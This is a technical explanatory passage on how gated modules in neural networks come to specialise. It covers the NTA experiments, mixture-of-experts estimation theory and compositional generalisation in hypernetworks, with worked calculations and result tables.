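While the gates are equal, the length of the blocks makes little difference. A longer block of A moves both modules further towards A, but the block of B that follows is just as long and moves them back by roughly the same amount.

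A small difference between the modules changes the outcome. Suppose module 1 resembles A slightly more than module 2 does. During an A block, module 1's gate rises above module 2's, so module 1 receives a larger share of the remaining updates towards A. During a B block, module 2 has the advantage and receives a larger share of the updates towards B. Both blocks widen the gap between the modules, so this part of the learning does not cancel out.

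Within a block, the difference between the gates grows roughly in proportion to the time since the switch. The modules diverge at a speed proportional to that difference, so the gain from one block grows with the square of its length. If a block of length one gives a gain of g, four such blocks give 4g, while two blocks of length two give 2 × 4g = 8g in the same total time.

Sandbrink and colleagues present this calculation as a guide to the mechanism, not a precise prediction. It ignores most of the change in the gates, which is reasonable only if a block is much shorter than the gates' time constant. In the main experiment, each block was about 33 times as long as the time constant. Stronger evidence comes from their runs with different block lengths but the same total training time, in which specialisation increased with block length.

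Without gates of this kind, training in blocks usually hurts performance. *Interleaved Multitask Learning with Energy Modulated Learning Progress* (2025) trained a multi-task network on three tasks, Push, Hit and Stack. Alternating among the tasks gave better results than training on them one after another, in any of the six possible orders. When Push came first, for example, performance on Push had dropped badly by the time the network had learned the other two. The blocked network was trained on each task in a single block, whereas the NTA network returned to each task many times, so comparing them does not show how much of the difference comes from the gates and how much from the repetition.

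A small lead may also need small learning steps to grow. The equations above treat learning as continuous, and the simulations came close to that. In linear networks with several parallel pathways, continuous learning tends to let a pathway with a small initial advantage take over a feature. According to *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026), large steps override this tendency. Large steps are stable only where the loss surface is not too sharply curved, which pushes the network back towards sharing each feature among its pathways. Nobody has yet repeated the NTA experiments with such large steps, but the result suggests caution in applying their findings to networks trained with large learning rates.

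### Gates without a gating layer, and a test on images

The NTA network has its modules and gates built in. To find out whether this built-in structure is necessary, Sandbrink and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear network with two fully connected layers, 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. The weights of the second layer learned six times as fast as those of the first and were subject to the nonnegativity penalty and the L2 norm penalty.

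Such a network can represent a gating solution. For each output, one hidden unit can store teacher A's row and another can store teacher B's. The second-layer weights that connect these two units to the output then work as gates, because raising one and lowering the other switches the network between the teachers' tasks without changing the first-layer weights.

Training produced this solution. For each output, the second layer gave a large weight to a single hidden unit, and that unit changed with the task. At later task switches, the network adapted mainly by changing its second layer, and it adapted faster with each switch. Without the penalties, each output used several hidden units, in the same pattern for every task. Sandbrink and colleagues describe faster learning and penalties in the second layer as both necessary and sufficient for the effect in this architecture. The hidden layer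 had exactly enough units to store both teachers, which probably made a clean division easier to learn.

Their test on images was smaller. They trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with about 90% accuracy. They then trained two gated modules on the 64 features in its last hidden layer. One task used the normal labels. The other renumbered the digits so that the even ones came first, which gave 4 the label 2 and 3 the label 6. The tasks alternated over 10 blocks. After the first few switches, the network with fast, penalised gates quickly recovered its original accuracy each time, while the comparison network had to relearn the labels.

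The gates opened selectively, as in the linear experiments. But the pretrained network had already extracted the visual features, which was the difficult part, so the modules only had to learn two ways of labelling them. The test shows that the mechanism can work in a nonlinear setting with two tasks. It gives little evidence about whether modules would emerge deep inside a large network that has to learn its features and gates together.

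### Specialisation in nonlinear networks

Nonlinear modules can specialise without blocks or especially fast gates. In *Guided by the Experts*, Liao and Kyrillidis (2025) analyse a mixture in which a sigmoid router computes each gate from the input, and the output is the gated sum of the experts' outputs. Each expert applies the function z³ − 3z to a weighted sum z of the inputs. The teacher has the same form, with weight vectors all at right angles to one another. The router and the experts train together on mixed data at the same learning rate.

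If the inputs have enough dimensions and the student has enough surplus experts, the student provably recovers the teacher's experts one after another, each together with its gate. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, a student with 25 experts recovered all five of the teacher's experts, each in exactly one student expert.

Here the expert learns before the router, whereas in a specialised NTA network the gates move first during a switch. Let z now stand for the alignment between a student expert and a teacher expert, which is close to 0 at the start and 1 for a perfect match. Early in training, the expert's alignment grows at a rate proportional to z², and the alignment of its router weights grows at a rate proportional to z³. The router therefore makes little progress until the expert has aligned with the teacher expert.

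The z² term also keeps two experts from learning the same thing. In suitable units of time, an expert that starts with an alignment of 0.02 reaches 0.5 at time 48. By then, a second expert that started at 0.01 has reached only 0.019, and the first expert takes over the role.

Long blocks and fast gates can therefore lead to specialisation, but they are not always required. However, Liao and Kyrillidis's result depends partly on the cubic function in their experts. The sum of two linear modules is also linear, so a blend is hard to tell from a component, and the cubic function removes much of that ambiguity. Their teacher's parts also do not overlap.

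*Sparks of cognitive flexibility* (Sommers, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division into fast and slow learning to harder data. It extends an earlier algorithm by Ali Hummos, who later directed the NTA study. The network classifies pictures of coloured shapes by whether they fit a hidden rule, such as "the wall is blue", which changes without warning every 800 images. A vector of 100 numbers, the context state, rescales the activity of the neurons in a pretrained image network. After an error, the algorithm takes up to 100 gradient steps on the context state alone, then one much smaller step on the weights that link the context state to the neurons and the neurons to the answer.

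The network needed fewer images to learn a rule than versions that had to adapt the image network's weights. By the later blocks, it could return to a familiar rule with almost perfect accuracy by changing only its context state. This ability came from the slow learning. When Sommers and colleagues kept the slow weights at their random starting values, changing the context state alone was far less effective. This fits the NTA account, in which gates become useful only after the weights they gate have learned something worth selecting.

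The system has no separate modules, though, so it tests the two speeds of learning but not specialisation. The context states also did not clearly group by colour or by the feature the rule was about.

*Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (Njupoun, Richards and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, GaTaP, that is more closely related to the NTA model. GaTaP uses the same gated sum in every layer of a nonlinear network, with a separate gate for each output unit of each module. For each task, it first solves for the gates with the weights fixed, then updates the weights on different examples with the gates fixed. This is the limiting case of fast gates.

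Each gate is calculated from two averages. The first, s, is the average product of the unit's output and the part of the layer's target that the other modules leave unexplained. The second, q, is the average square of the unit's output. If s is smaller in size than a threshold α, the gate is zero. Otherwise, the gate is s moved towards zero by α, then divided by q. With α = 0.1 and q = 0.5, an s of 0.3 gives a gate of 0.4, and an s of 0.08 gives a gate of zero. The targets for the hidden layers come from target propagation, which works backwards from the correct output to estimate what each layer should have produced.

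Njupoun and colleagues trained the network on one pair of MNIST digits after another, then froze the weights. Average accuracy on the learned pairs was 97.8%, compared with 30.1% for ordinary backpropagation and 45.6% for elastic weight consolidation, which limits how much the weights that matter for earlier tasks can change. The gap probably overstates the protection the gates give, because GaTaP refits its gates to labelled examples of each pair before the test, which in effect reveals the two digits to expect. Guessing between two digits would give 50%, so the ordinary network was probably outputting digits from other pairs.

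The same frozen weights also handled new pairings of familiar digits once the gates were refitted. The fitted gates were nearly identical for tasks with the same two digits and almost orthogonal for tasks with no digit in common. A similar but weaker trend appeared on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The gates thus selected similar units for related tasks, but this alone is not evidence of reuse.

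## Where specialisation weakens: overlapping tasks and surplus modules

The NTA experiments described so far used orthogonal teachers and one module per teacher. Someone who trains a modular network on new data usually doesn't know how much the tasks overlap or how many components they contain. Sandbrink and colleagues relaxed both conditions in smaller supplementary experiments.

### Two teachers that grow more alike

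One experiment varied the cosine similarity between two teachers used to train a two-module network. Specialisation declined gradually as the similarity rose. This evidence is thin because it comes from one random seed and ten blocks. The gates and weights also had the same time constant, 0.016, and negative gates carried no penalty. The experiment therefore does not show how the network from the main experiment, which had much faster gates, would respond to the same overlap.

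A short calculation suggests why the decline is gradual. Suppose teachers A and B have the same length r and similarity s, and each module has already learned one of them. After a switch from A to B the error is B − A, and gradient descent reduces it through the gates and the weights together. At the moment of the switch, the gates reduce it faster than the weights by a factor of

r²(1 − s) × τw/τc.

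If each of a teacher's ten rows has length one, r² is 10. With equal time constants, the gates then adapt ten times as fast as the weights when the teachers are orthogonal, five times as fast at a similarity of 0.5, and no faster at 0.9. The modules lose more of what they had learned when the weights do more of the adapting after a switch.

Overlap also slows the early growth of specialisation. In the approximation that explains the benefit of long blocks, the gain from one block is proportional to the squared error, which shrinks with 1 − s. At a similarity of s = 0.5, a block must be about 1.4 times as long to produce the same gain.

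The measurements are also harder to interpret when tasks overlap. If teachers A and B are orthogonal, an even blend of the two scores 0.71 against each. At a similarity of 0.5, the same blend scores 0.87, while a perfect copy of A already scores 0.5 against B. The gap between a specialised and an unspecialised module therefore narrows even if the training is unchanged. The error just after a switch is also smaller for similar teachers, so a low loss at that point does not necessarily mean that the network adapts quickly.

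Sandbrink and colleagues also varied the overlap in an image test, this time with 10 seeds. They used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and alternated between the original labels and a reordered version. One reordering ran from upper-body to lower-body clothing and left two labels unchanged. The other ran from warm-weather to cold-weather clothing and left five unchanged. As mappings from old labels to new ones, the reorderings have similarities of 0.2 and 0.5 with the original.

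The network switched at a similar speed in both cases. Its baseline accuracy was higher with the second reordering, as expected, because a network that has not yet switched still gets the unchanged classes right. The similar speed shows that moderate overlap need not prevent fast switching. It provides little evidence about decomposition, because one module per labelling is enough and neither module has to isolate what the two labellings share.

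### Three tasks built from three components

In a more demanding experiment, the network trained only on the tasks A + B, A + C and B + C, never on A, B or C alone. Any two of these tasks have a similarity of 1/2. The network had three modules, 20 inputs and 6 outputs, and trained for 50 blocks with 10 seeds. Sandbrink and colleagues report that it solved the tasks, that its modules came to match A, B and C, and that its gates followed the structure of the tasks, with two gates open for each task.

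The low error alone is weak evidence, because other sets of modules also produce it. The table gives three examples for teachers of length one.

| Modules | Gates for A + B | Best match between a module and one teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 2A, 2B, 2C | ½, ½, 0 | 1 |
| A + B, A + C, B + C | 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 |
| (5A + 2B − C)/3, (5B + 2C − A)/3, (5C + 2A − B)/3 | ⅔, ⅓, 0 | 0.91 |

All three networks solve every task exactly. Their gates are never negative and always add up to one, so their L1 penalty is also zero. There are infinitely many such solutions, because the three tasks are points in a plane and any three modules in that plane work if the triangle they form contains all three points.

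The loss therefore does not distinguish decomposition from storing each task whole. The main evidence in the experiment is the direct comparison of the modules with the teachers, which does distinguish them. The gates add some support. Two open gates per task rule out the second row of the table but not the third. If both gates were exactly ½ for every task, only decomposition into the components would remain possible.

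### Why training might prefer the components

Sandbrink and colleagues do not explain why training arrived at A, B and C, since their mathematical analysis assumes orthogonal tasks. A preference for small weights cannot be the reason, because if the gates sum to one, the component modules have a total squared length of 12 and the whole-task modules only 6.

Speed of switching is a more promising candidate. To go from A + B to A + C, a whole-task network has to move one gate from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. A component network leaves the gate for A unchanged and moves the other two by only ½. The error, C − B, also pushes the component network's gates twice as hard, because the module 2C overlaps more with that error than the module A + C does. With the weights held fixed, the component network therefore switches four times as fast.

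This could matter a good deal here because the gates, with a time constant of 0.03, were only a little faster than the weights, at 0.05. Every switch therefore disturbs the modules somewhat, and would disturb whole-task modules more. The components may simply be the solution that survives repeated switching. Sandbrink and colleagues did not test this idea. They also list no unconstrained comparison network for the experiment, so it is unclear how much the gate penalties contributed.

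The experiment is also limited because three components form exactly three pairs, so a network with three modules can store either the components or the whole tasks. A similar experiment with four components and four modules would remove the second possibility, since four components form six pairs and four modules could not hold every task whole.

However, it would introduce a different one. Suppose the four modules hold A + B + C − D, A + B − C + D, A − B + C + D and −A + B + C + D. Gates of ½ on the first two produce A + B, and the other pairs of modules produce the other five tasks in the same way. When the components are orthogonal and equally long, a reflection turns the modules 2A, 2B, 2C and 2D into these blends but leaves the set of six tasks unchanged. It swaps A + D with B + C and maps each of the other four pairs to itself. With random starting weights and a random order of tasks,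 nothing in gradient descent favours the components over the blends, so the success with three components may not extend to larger sets of pairs. Adding A alone as a task would remove this symmetry, because the blends can produce A only with a negative gate.

### More modules than tasks

When a network has more modules than it needs, several gates can open for a reason that has nothing to do with composition. Sandbrink and colleagues gave a network four modules for two orthogonal tasks. Without a cost on large weights, it spread each task over several modules and kept their gates open together. They then added the penalty

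(λ / 2Pd) × the sum of all squared weights,

where P is the number of modules, d the number of inputs and λ = 0.77. Now two modules specialised, one for each task, and the gates of the other two decayed to zero. The modules that specialised were those whose random starting weights happened to be better aligned with the teachers.

The effect follows from the way gates and weights trade off. Suppose several modules all point in the direction of teacher A, with gates c₁, c₂ and so on. The smallest total squared length with which they can produce A exactly is

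r² / Σₚ cₚ².

If the gates sum to one, the weight penalty is r² with one open gate, 2r² with two equal gates and 4r² with four. The penalty therefore favours a single module, whereas without it these solutions are equally good. This result depends on the L1 penalty, which holds the sum of the gates near one. An L2 penalty would instead hold Σₚ cₚ² near one. The weight penalty would then be r² however many modules shared the task, so it would do little to close the duplicates.

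The same arithmetic suggests that using a weight penalty to remove duplicates may also discourage decomposition. When gates sum to one, the penalty is smaller for storing A + B, A + C and B + C whole than for storing their components. The penalty also keeps shrinking a module whose gate is closed, even though the task error leaves it unchanged, so a network would slowly lose a task that was absent for long enough.

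This experiment also used a single seed. The settings list two values for each gate penalty, one about 2.8 times the other. If these belong to the runs with and without the weight penalty, those runs differed in their gate penalties as well.

Duplicate modules can still be well specialised. If two modules both hold A, each matches its teacher perfectly, and the network has one more module than it needs. But duplication makes the number of open gates ambiguous, because two open gates may combine different components or add two copies of the same one. Closing one gate distinguishes the two cases. If the modules are copies, the output keeps its direction, and increasing the remaining gate restores it. If they hold A and B, the output loses a component that rescaling cannot restore.

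### Depth and the sharing of work

Sandbrink and colleagues link the splitting of tasks to an earlier theory of parallel pathways, but its best-known result suggests the opposite. In *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) studied networks in which each pathway is a chain of weight matrices and the pathways' outputs are added. The networks had no gates and learned one fixed task. The theory divides such a task into independent features, each a pattern that links certain inputs to certain outputs, and tracks how much of each feature every pathway learns.

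In the simulations, two pathways with layers of 1,000 units learned 15 properties of eight items. With two weight matrices per pathway, the pathways shared the features roughly evenly. With three or four, the split was uneven, and with seven, each of the strongest features was mainly in one pathway. Networks with ReLU or tanh nonlinearities showed the same trend.

Depth has this effect because the matrices in a chain multiply. Take the simplified starting point used in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, where all D matrices of a pathway carry a feature with the same strength s. The pathway then contributes sᴰ to the output, and each matrix learns at a rate proportional to sᴰ⁻¹, the product of the others. Suppose two pathways start with strengths of 0.10 and 0.09 and have to produce a total of 1. Very small learning steps then lead to these shares:

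| Matrices per pathway | Final share of the leading pathway |
|---|---|
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 99.8% |

An NTA module multiplies two learned factors, a gate and a matrix, so it resembles the shallowest of these pathways. All the gates also start at ½, so every module gets nearly the same updates at first. The splitting over surplus modules therefore agrees with what Shi and colleagues found for shallow pathways, rather than with their main result, that deep pathways concentrate each feature.

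Deeper modules might therefore drop their duplicates without a weight penalty, but that would not guarantee a useful division of labour. Shi and colleagues note that different features do not generally tend towards different pathways, so two features can end up in the same pathway while another pathway does little.

Large learning steps work against this concentration, as the previous section described, but how strongly they do so also depends on depth. According to *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, spreading a feature evenly over H pathways of L matrices multiplies the sharpness of the loss, which limits the stable step size, by H^(2/L − 1). For two pathways of 20 matrices the factor is about 0.54, so large steps clearly favour sharing. For pathways of two matrices, the case closest to the NTA model, the factor is exactly 1, so this effect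 favours neither sharing nor concentration.

### What surplus experts cost

In statistical theory, duplicate experts also slow the estimation of parameters, at least in mixtures where a single expert generates each output. *Statistical Perspective of Top-K Sparse Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (2023) analyses models with more experts than the process that generated the data. If exactly one fitted expert matches a true expert, the error in its parameters shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) with n observations, as it would in a model of the right size, even if other experts have duplicates. If two or more fitted experts match the same true expert, the error shrinks more slowly, and additional duplicates slow it further.

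*Demystifying Softmax Gating Function in Gaussian Mixture of Experts* (2023) therefore advises against choosing far more experts than the true number, and suggests merging similar experts after training, which can recover the true number if there is enough data. *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) finds that surplus experts have a similar drawback in Bayesian estimation, but adds that there may be no true number of experts unless a mixture of the assumed kind generated the data. So it can be impossible to say which experts in a language model are surplus, though one can still ask whether two of them do the same work.

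### Similar experts that are active together

Even with the right number of experts, similar ones are hard to separate. The error bound that Nguyen and colleagues derive in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* contains the factor Δ^−(2K−2), for K active experts and a smallest difference of Δ between experts. Even at a moderate separation of 0.5, the factor rises quickly:

| Active experts K | Factor at Δ = 0.5 |
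|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 16,384 |

The rest of the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2), so offsetting a factor of 64 takes about 4,000 times as much data. This estimate compares only the separation factors, but other constants in the bound also change with K.

The exponent comes from how the proof compares the fitted experts with the true ones. At a given input, the K fitted outputs and K true outputs are 2K points on a line, and the proof interpolates values at these points with a polynomial of degree up to 2K − 1. The first-order term introduces no extra factor when points lie close together, but each of the remaining 2K − 2 orders can introduce another factor of 1/Δ.

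The number of experts that resemble one another matters, not only the total number. For models in which all experts are active, Nguyen and colleagues show that well-separated clusters reduce the exponent to 2m − 2, where m is the size of the largest cluster. Eight experts in four distinct pairs would then have a factor of 4 at Δ = 0.5, compared with 16,384 for a single group of eight. The result assumes that the fitted experts already fall into the correct clusters.

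Sparse routing lowers the exponent by reducing K, but it also reduces how much can be learned about each expert from the data. The bound with exponent 2K − 2 covers only combinations of experts that the router selects often enough. Nguyen and colleagues extend the guarantee to rare combinations for linear experts whose coefficients form one cluster, with two active at a time. The guaranteed error then shrinks only as n^(−1/14), ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes about 16,000 times as much data. The matching between fitted and true experts may also differ from one combination to the next, so even this guarantee does not show that an expert is the same function wherever it is active.

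These are all upper bounds, so the true errors may be much smaller. The theory also assumes that the number of experts is correct and that training finds the best fit, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do.

The bounds do not carry over directly to the NTA model or to language models, which add the gated outputs of their experts. In this theory, as in the likelihood error of 1991, each output comes from just one of the active experts, plus noise. Suppose two experts predict 0 and 2, each with a gate of 1/2. In the mixture, repeated outputs for the same input scatter around 0 and around 2, and with enough data both values become visible. A gated sum outputs 1 every time. Experts that predict 1 and 1, or −1 and 3, give the same sum, so repeating that input cannot distinguish these pairs. To separate experts whose outputs are added, the data have to contain inputs or tasks that combine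 them differently.

The guarantee for top-1 routing covers each expert only on inputs for which the router selects it, and it holds even if two experts are identical. A top-1 network that stores A + B, A + C and B + C in separate experts can recover the selected function perfectly even though no expert has learned A by itself.

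## Which combinations must be learned before new ones can be solved

A network can train on only a small share of the possible combinations, so modules are most useful when training on those few lets it solve the rest. In a linear network, the last step is to add up the modules' outputs, so modules learned separately can be combined. If a nonlinear step follows the sum, modules that have never trained together may not work together, even if each works perfectly alone.

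### Modules learned one at a time

Sandbrink and colleagues trained a network on the single teachers A, B and C, then switched it to their pairwise sums. The network adapted quickly by changing its gates, while the comparison network adapted much more slowly. Both networks used the same time constants, 0.03 for the gates and 0.2 for the weights, so this test, unlike the main experiment, can isolate the effect of the gate penalties.

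The weights kept training on the new tasks along with the gates. They probably had to change somewhat, because the L1 penalty favours gates of ½ and ½, which produce A + B only if the modules grow to 2A and 2B. Sandbrink and colleagues report that the modules kept their specialisation after the switch, but they measured it by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so it would not show this growth.

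In a second test, each row of each module had its own gate, and the new tasks took alternate rows from different teachers. A task might take rows 1, 3 and 5 from A and rows 2, 4 and 6 from B, which no weighted sum of whole modules can produce. The gates learned 40 times as fast as the weights. A large difference in speed matters more here because each gate receives only its own row's contribution. The network with penalties again adapted quickly, unlike the one without them.

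Both tests measure how fast a network adapts to a new combination. They don't show whether it could solve one without further training, or by refitting its gates alone. Refitting the gates is enough in a linear network whose modules hold A and B exactly, because setting both gates to 1 produces exactly A + B, even if the two modules have never been open together.

### When a nonlinear step follows the sum

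Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, studied networks in which the gated sum feeds a layer of hidden neurons. The output is

y = Σᵢ aᵢ ψ(Σₚ cₚ wₚᵢ · x).

Here wₚᵢ is the row of weights that module p contributes to hidden neuron i, and cₚ is the module's gate. ψ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and aᵢ is neuron i's output weight, which is the same for every task. The expression inside the brackets is the familiar gated sum. Schug and colleagues call the whole system a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network, because the gates and modules together determine the weights of the hidden layer.

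A teacher of this form generates the tasks. Each task opens a few of the teacher's modules, with gate values that the student never observes. The student has its own modules, which all tasks share, and it fits separate gates to examples of each task. After training, the student's modules stay fixed. The student passes the test if, for every new combination, some setting of its gates matches the teacher on all inputs. This test is stricter than the one in the linear experiments, where the weights could keep changing.

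A student with hidden neurons can learn two modules perfectly but store their neurons in different orders, because exchanging two hidden neurons, along with their output weights, leaves the output unchanged. The linear network doesn't have this problem. The first row of every module produces the first output, so the targets fix the order of the rows.

Suppose there are two hidden ReLU neurons, each with an output weight of 1. For some input, the teacher's module 1 sends 3 and −1 to the two neurons, and its module 6 sends −2 and 1. The student has copied module 1 but stored module 6 with its neurons swapped.

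| Open modules | Sent to neuron 1 | Sent to neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1, teacher and student | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Module 6, teacher | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Module 6, student | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Modules 1 and 6, teacher | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Modules 1 and 6, student | 4 | −3 | 4 |

The mismatch appears only when both modules are open, since the student makes no errors on either module alone for any input.

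### The conditions for solving every combination

Schug and colleagues prove that a student with zero training error can solve every combination of the teacher's modules if three main conditions hold:

- Every module appears in at least one training combination. They call this compositional support.
- Shared modules link the training combinations. Two combinations are linked if they have a module in common, and a chain of such links must lead from any combination to any other. They call this connected support.
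- The student has exactly as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data for each task, inputs that cover the whole input space and at least as many inputs as modules. The teacher must have no redundant neurons, and tasks that combine the same modules must mix them in different proportions. Tasks such as 0.6A + 0.7B and 0.9A + 0.2B provide this variation, but many tasks that all equal A + B would not.

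Their example has six modules, and the training combinations are 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. The new task combines 1 and 6. Every module has appeared in training, so the first condition holds. But the combinations form two separate groups, one with modules 1, 2 and 3 and the other with modules 4, 5 and 6. Joint training forces the modules within each group to store their neurons in the same order, but that order can differ between the groups. Modules 1 and 6 can therefore fail when combined, as in the table above.

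Adding the combination of modules 3 and 4 fixes this, because the student can solve that combination only if both modules use the same order. Module 3 already shares an order with 1 and 2, and module 4 with 5 and 6, so all six modules now use the same order. The student can then solve the task with modules 1 and 6, although they have never been open together.

Tasks that use one module each can never be connected, because none of them requires two modules to be compatible. In a nonlinear network, learning the components separately may therefore produce modules that work only alone. The network of Sandbrink and colleagues could learn A, B and C separately and then combine them because it is linear and has no hidden neurons to put in the wrong order.

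The proof starts with a single task. If the student matches the teacher on every input, its hidden neurons must match the teacher's one for one, though possibly in a different order and, with ReLU, with some signs reversed. The proof then shows that the order is the same for all tasks with the same combination of modules. If two combinations share module 2, the student's order for each combination must also fit module 2 alone. No two neurons of module 2 have parallel weights, so only one order fits, and both combinations must have the same order. Repeating this argument along a chain of shared modules fixes a single order for the whole network.

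The number of training tasks can be small. For a combination of d modules, d + 1 randomly chosen tasks are enough, so three are enough for a pair. A hundred modules can be linked in a chain using 99 of their 4,950 possible pairs, which takes 297 tasks. The guarantee then covers all the other pairs and combinations of three or more modules.

The theorem applies only to students that have already reached zero error. It does not guarantee that gradient descent will find such a student, or that a limited number of examples per task will be enough. The conditions are necessary only for the guarantee, so a student trained on disconnected tasks could still happen to store its neurons in a consistent order.

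### Why a larger student can fail

A student with spare modules can store each training task whole if it has at least as many modules as there are tasks. Spare hidden neurons cause a less obvious problem. Schug and colleagues illustrate it with a teacher that has three modules but only one hidden neuron. The training tasks combine module 1 with module 2, and module 2 with module 3, so the combinations are connected and include every module.

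Their student has three hidden neurons. The first receives modules 1 and 2, the second modules 2 and 3, and the third only module 2. The output adds the first two neurons and subtracts the third. Suppose the neurons are ReLUs and modules 1, 2 and 3 send 3, 1 and −2 for some input.

| Open modules | Sent to the teacher's neuron | Teacher's output | Sent to the student's neurons | Student's output |
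|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4, 1, 1 | 4 + 1 − 1 = 4 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | 1, −1, 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 3, −2, 0 | 3 + 0 − 0 = 3 |

In training, the third neuron cancels the extra copy of module 2. The student therefore makes no errors on either training combination, but it has no neuron that receives both module 1 and module 3. No setting of its gates can reproduce the teacher's response to that combination on every input.

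The student has in effect learned each training combination separately, even though it has the right number of modules. Counting modules is therefore not enough to tell whether a network has the spare capacity to do this.

### Solving every combination without isolating the components

A student that passes the test need not have one module for each of the teacher's. Schug and colleagues show that its modules match the teacher's only up to an invertible linear mixture, apart from the order and scale of the neurons. They call this linear identification. In their notation, if z is the list of the teacher's gates for a task, the student's gates are

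ẑ = Fz,

where F is an invertible matrix that is the same for every task. The student's modules are mixed in the opposite way, so the effects cancel.

For example, modules A + B and A − B contain the same information as A and B. With gates c₁ and c₂, they produce

c₁(A + B) + c₂(A − B) = (c₁ + c₂)A + (c₁ − c₂)B.

With suitable gates, the mixed modules can produce any combination of A and B, so they can solve every new task that the separate modules can. Success on new combinations therefore shows that the modules together contain the components, but not that each module contains just one.

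This freedom depends on negative gates. If c₁ and c₂ cannot be negative, the output of the mixed modules always contains at least as much of A as of B, in absolute size, so the modules can produce A alone but not B alone. The nonnegativity penalty used by Sandbrink and colleagues therefore discourages this mixture if B is one of the tasks.

The NTA network's nonnegativity and L1 penalties do not rule out every module that mixes A and B. For example, modules 2A − B and 2B − A produce A with gates of ⅔ and ⅓, and B with gates of ⅓ and ⅔. Neither penalty applies, because the gates are positive and sum to one in both cases. If the modules also had to be nonnegative mixtures of A and B, the only possible modules would be A and B themselves, up to scale.

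A preference for sparse gates can narrow the choice further. Schug and colleagues cite earlier work by Sebastien Lachapelle and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty to separate the components in sparse linear combinations of features. The example above suggests why this can work. Suppose A and B are orthogonal and every module must have length one. Separate modules for A and B can produce A with a single gate of 1. If the modules are instead 2A − B and 2B − A, rescaled to length one, producing A takes two gates that add up to √5, or about 2.24. A penalty on the total size of the gates therefore favours the separate modules.

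A mixture of components may work just as well for prediction as separate components. But linear identification is not enough for someone who wants to remove one component by closing one gate, or to know what a module does.

### Tests against networks without modules

Schug and colleagues first checked the theorem in small teacher-student networks. They measured how well the student's hidden neurons matched the teacher's after correcting for the linear mixture. The match was close when the training combinations were connected and noticeably worse when they were not. This held for tasks with continuous gate values and for tasks that turned modules on or off.

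The main comparison used a teacher whose modules set the weights of several layers. Each task combined between one and K of the teacher's M modules, and a quarter of the possible combinations were held out for testing. Two of the students were hypernetworks. The linear one, like the teacher, added its modules in proportion to its gates. The nonlinear one used a small network to convert a description of the task into weights. For each new task, the linear student fitted only its gates to the examples and the nonlinear student fitted only its description, with the shared weights fixed.

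The other two students were monolithic networks, which have no separate modules. One used ANIL, which shares a feature network among all tasks and fits a new output layer to each. The other used MAML, which learns shared starting weights and then adjusts them for each task. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| Modules M, maximum per task K | Combinations | ANIL | MAML | Linear hypernetwork | Nonlinear hypernetwork |
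|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | Training | 66.5 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 98.1 |
| 4, 2 | Held out | 60.8 | 55.4 | 76.4 | 90.9 |
| 8, 4 | Training | 60.9 | 63.0 | 93.6 | 95.8 |
| 8, 4 | Held out | 60.6 | 62.8 | 93.5 | 95.7 |
| 8, 1 | Training | 66.2 | 65.4 | 88.1 | 95.9 |
| 8, 1 | Held out | 55.8 | 47.4 | 26.7 | 26.9 |

With eight modules and up to four per task, the hypernetworks scored more than 30 points higher than the monolithic networks on held-out combinations. But the monolithic networks did just as badly on the combinations they had trained on. In this setting they mainly struggled to adapt to the tasks at all, so the gap is weak evidence about recombination. The hypernetworks also had an advantage because the teacher had a similar structure.

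Other results give better evidence that the hypernetworks used the modular structure. When the training combinations were connected and complete, a linear formula recovered the teacher's gates almost perfectly from the student's description of a held-out task. Recovery was worse when a module was missing from training, and worse still when the training combinations were disconnected. The formula also worked for the nonlinear hypernetwork, which the theorem does not cover.

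In the last two rows of the table, every training task used a single module. Both hypernetworks did very badly on held-out tasks, much worse than the monolithic networks. Schug and colleagues attribute this to the lack of connections, which is consistent with the theorem. But another cause, such as modules missing from training, may have contributed, because both hypernetworks were also only about 27% accurate on held-out tasks with one module, where the order of the neurons cannot matter.

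The theorem guarantees success on combinations of any size, but the trained networks became less accurate as the combinations grew. After training with eight modules and at most two per task, the nonlinear hypernetwork reached 96% on held-out combinations. Its accuracy fell to 78% when K rose to four in the test, and to 33% when K rose to eight. The linear hypernetwork declined more slowly, from 87% to 83% and then 61%. Allowing more gradient steps to fit the new task helped somewhat, which suggests that finding the right gates was part of the problem.

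The number of training tasks needed for 90% accuracy on held-out combinations also grew quickly with the number of modules. The guarantee that a few tasks per combination are enough applies to perfect students with unlimited data, so it is a poor guide to how much training a real network needs.

### Less artificial tasks and larger students

Two further tests used simple grid worlds that were not built from network modules. In one, an agent collected coloured objects, and hidden preferences determined what each colour was worth. In each task, these preferences were the sum of at most three of eight preference modules. The networks had to use examples of optimal behaviour to estimate the value of each action in a new layout.

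Both hypernetworks had lower errors than ANIL and MAML on new combinations of preferences. Their errors rose when the training combinations formed separate clusters, even though the number of combinations was similar. This shows that connectedness matters even when the teacher and student have different forms.

In the other grid world, a goal specified a maze, a target object, an action to perform on it and the quadrant where it was located. The hypernetworks were again more accurate than the monolithic networks on new combinations, but they lost more accuracy when one quadrant was missing from training. One would expect a larger loss from a network that relies on having learned each part.

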